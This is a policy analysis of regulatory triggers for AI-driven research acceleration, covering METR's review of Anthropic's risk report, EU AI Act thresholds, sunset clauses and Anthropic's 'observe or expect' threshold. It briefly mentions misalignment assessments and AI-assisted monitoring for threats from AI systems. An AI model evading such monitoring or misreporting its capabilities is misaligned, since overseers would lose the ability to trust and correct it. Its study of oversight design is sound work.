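The speed of individual researchers should give an earlier signal than the pace of overall progress. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double that pace. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so methods alone would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double it. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and computing for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers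 would therefore have to work roughly four to nine times as fast, and Cotra raises the estimate to ten because new ideas become harder to find.

Making researchers three times as fast would raise the pace of progress by only a third to a half, by the simple version of the same reasoning. A trigger at that point would go off well before progress doubled, if anyone could measure researchers' speed reliably. Researchers' own opinions are a poor measure of their speed. METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

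METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time, which would be more objective than a survey but raises privacy concerns.

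The computing figures that a company gives a government could also reveal its strategy to competitors, so Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. A company might understate its automation for fear of government action. Independent testers could check its figures, but many testers depend on the company for access.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology's risks, and that Anthropic invited METR to carry out its assessment. METR is funded by donations, but a tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company applies no pressure.

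The terms of access can create pressure too. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not use that right or redact anything, and METR expected later reviews to have different terms. A law could guarantee testers access and let officials, not the company, decide what to withhold from the public. Congress could act sooner by using its existing power to subpoena documents. Mowshowitz suggests that it subpoena METR's full report and Anthropic's other evidence on automation.

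### Powers that officials can use at once

A legislature can pass a law that takes effect only when a model crosses a trigger. Most of the response is then done before the trigger, when there is less urgency. If the law starts automatically and companies get three months to comply, the chance of finishing in time is 0.75 in the table at the start of this section, compared with 0.15 if legislators start work on the law at the trigger. An agency could instead keep an interim final rule ready, though a court might doubt that a long-expected event is an emergency.

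The main difficulty is getting legislators to vote on a problem that hasn't happened yet. A law can also go out of date before it is needed, especially if it names a benchmark that saturates or that its makers withdraw.

The EU's AI Act deals with the second problem by letting officials change a threshold. A general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations automatically counts as having the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. The Commission can change that number through a delegated act, for example if better algorithms make smaller training runs more powerful. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Once the Commission has written and adopted an update, it therefore normally takes another three to six months. The Digital Omnibus, an ordinary amendment that the EU passed unusually quickly,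 took eight months.

The Act also includes a reporting duty that applies without a decision by an official. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. The duty can apply before training finishes because developers plan large training runs in advance, whereas they can't plan a benchmark score in the same way. But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor indicator of how much research the model does.

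The AI Act's testing requirements don't name any benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording doesn't become obsolete when a benchmark saturates, but it can't work as a trigger because companies and officials could argue about which tests qualify.

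Changing a threshold changes whom the law binds, and critics can reasonably object to leaving that to unelected officials. The EU allows its legislators to delegate only non-essential parts of a law, and either the Parliament or the Council can block an update or take the power back. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a new law to overturn an agency's threshold, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber can't veto an executive decision. Congress could still limit the agency in advance by setting a range for the threshold. California's SB 53 delegates less. A state department recommends changes to the law's main definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

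Expiry dates also make measures more legitimate and limit the harm from a false alarm. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons voted every six months on keeping its temporary powers. But temporary measures often become permanent. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A divided legislature may instead let a useful measure lapse. Requiring a new assessment of research automation before each renewal vote would at least give legislators current evidence.

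### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the policy, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

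Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows why the policy allows for expectations. On 26 October 2026, the company warned in the prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's future pace.

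The decision allowed for expectations, but it may still not have been early. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost 17 weeks before the announcement, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Forecasts had also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

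Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for threats from staff or AI systems. It also calls for more security research, alignment assessments, and reports that outsiders review. The policy reserves stricter measures for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will host outside evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, but Anthropic wants other steps to slow progress to apply to everyone.

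A government could copy the "observe or expect" test and require only that automation be a plausible cause, not a proven one. Zinner found the announcement only in Anthropic's prospectus, with no separate statement in the company's newsroom. Under US securities law, investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to be accurate. Legislators could attach similar penalties to reports on research automation, including those from companies that don't sell shares to the public.

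Anthropic's freedom to decide would be much harder to copy. It can act on its own forecasts without defending them in court, whereas a regulator that imposed duties on the same basis would probably face a legal challenge. METR saw the forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so outsiders can't check the basis for Anthropic's decision. Anthropic can also rewrite its threshold quickly. The version that Chan and colleagues quoted in March compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, but by July the policy used a different baseline.

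A company is also more likely to forecast honestly when doing so does it little harm. Anthropic's announcement mostly committed it to work it had planned for itself. If the announcement had stopped a training run, the company would have had a reason to forecast a speed-up just below two. A government could reduce that incentive by setting a lower threshold, such as a speed-up of 1.5, above which the company would have to show that its progress was not about to double. By Anthropic's published estimate, that duty would have begun in late September, about six weeks before the company announced that it had met its threshold.
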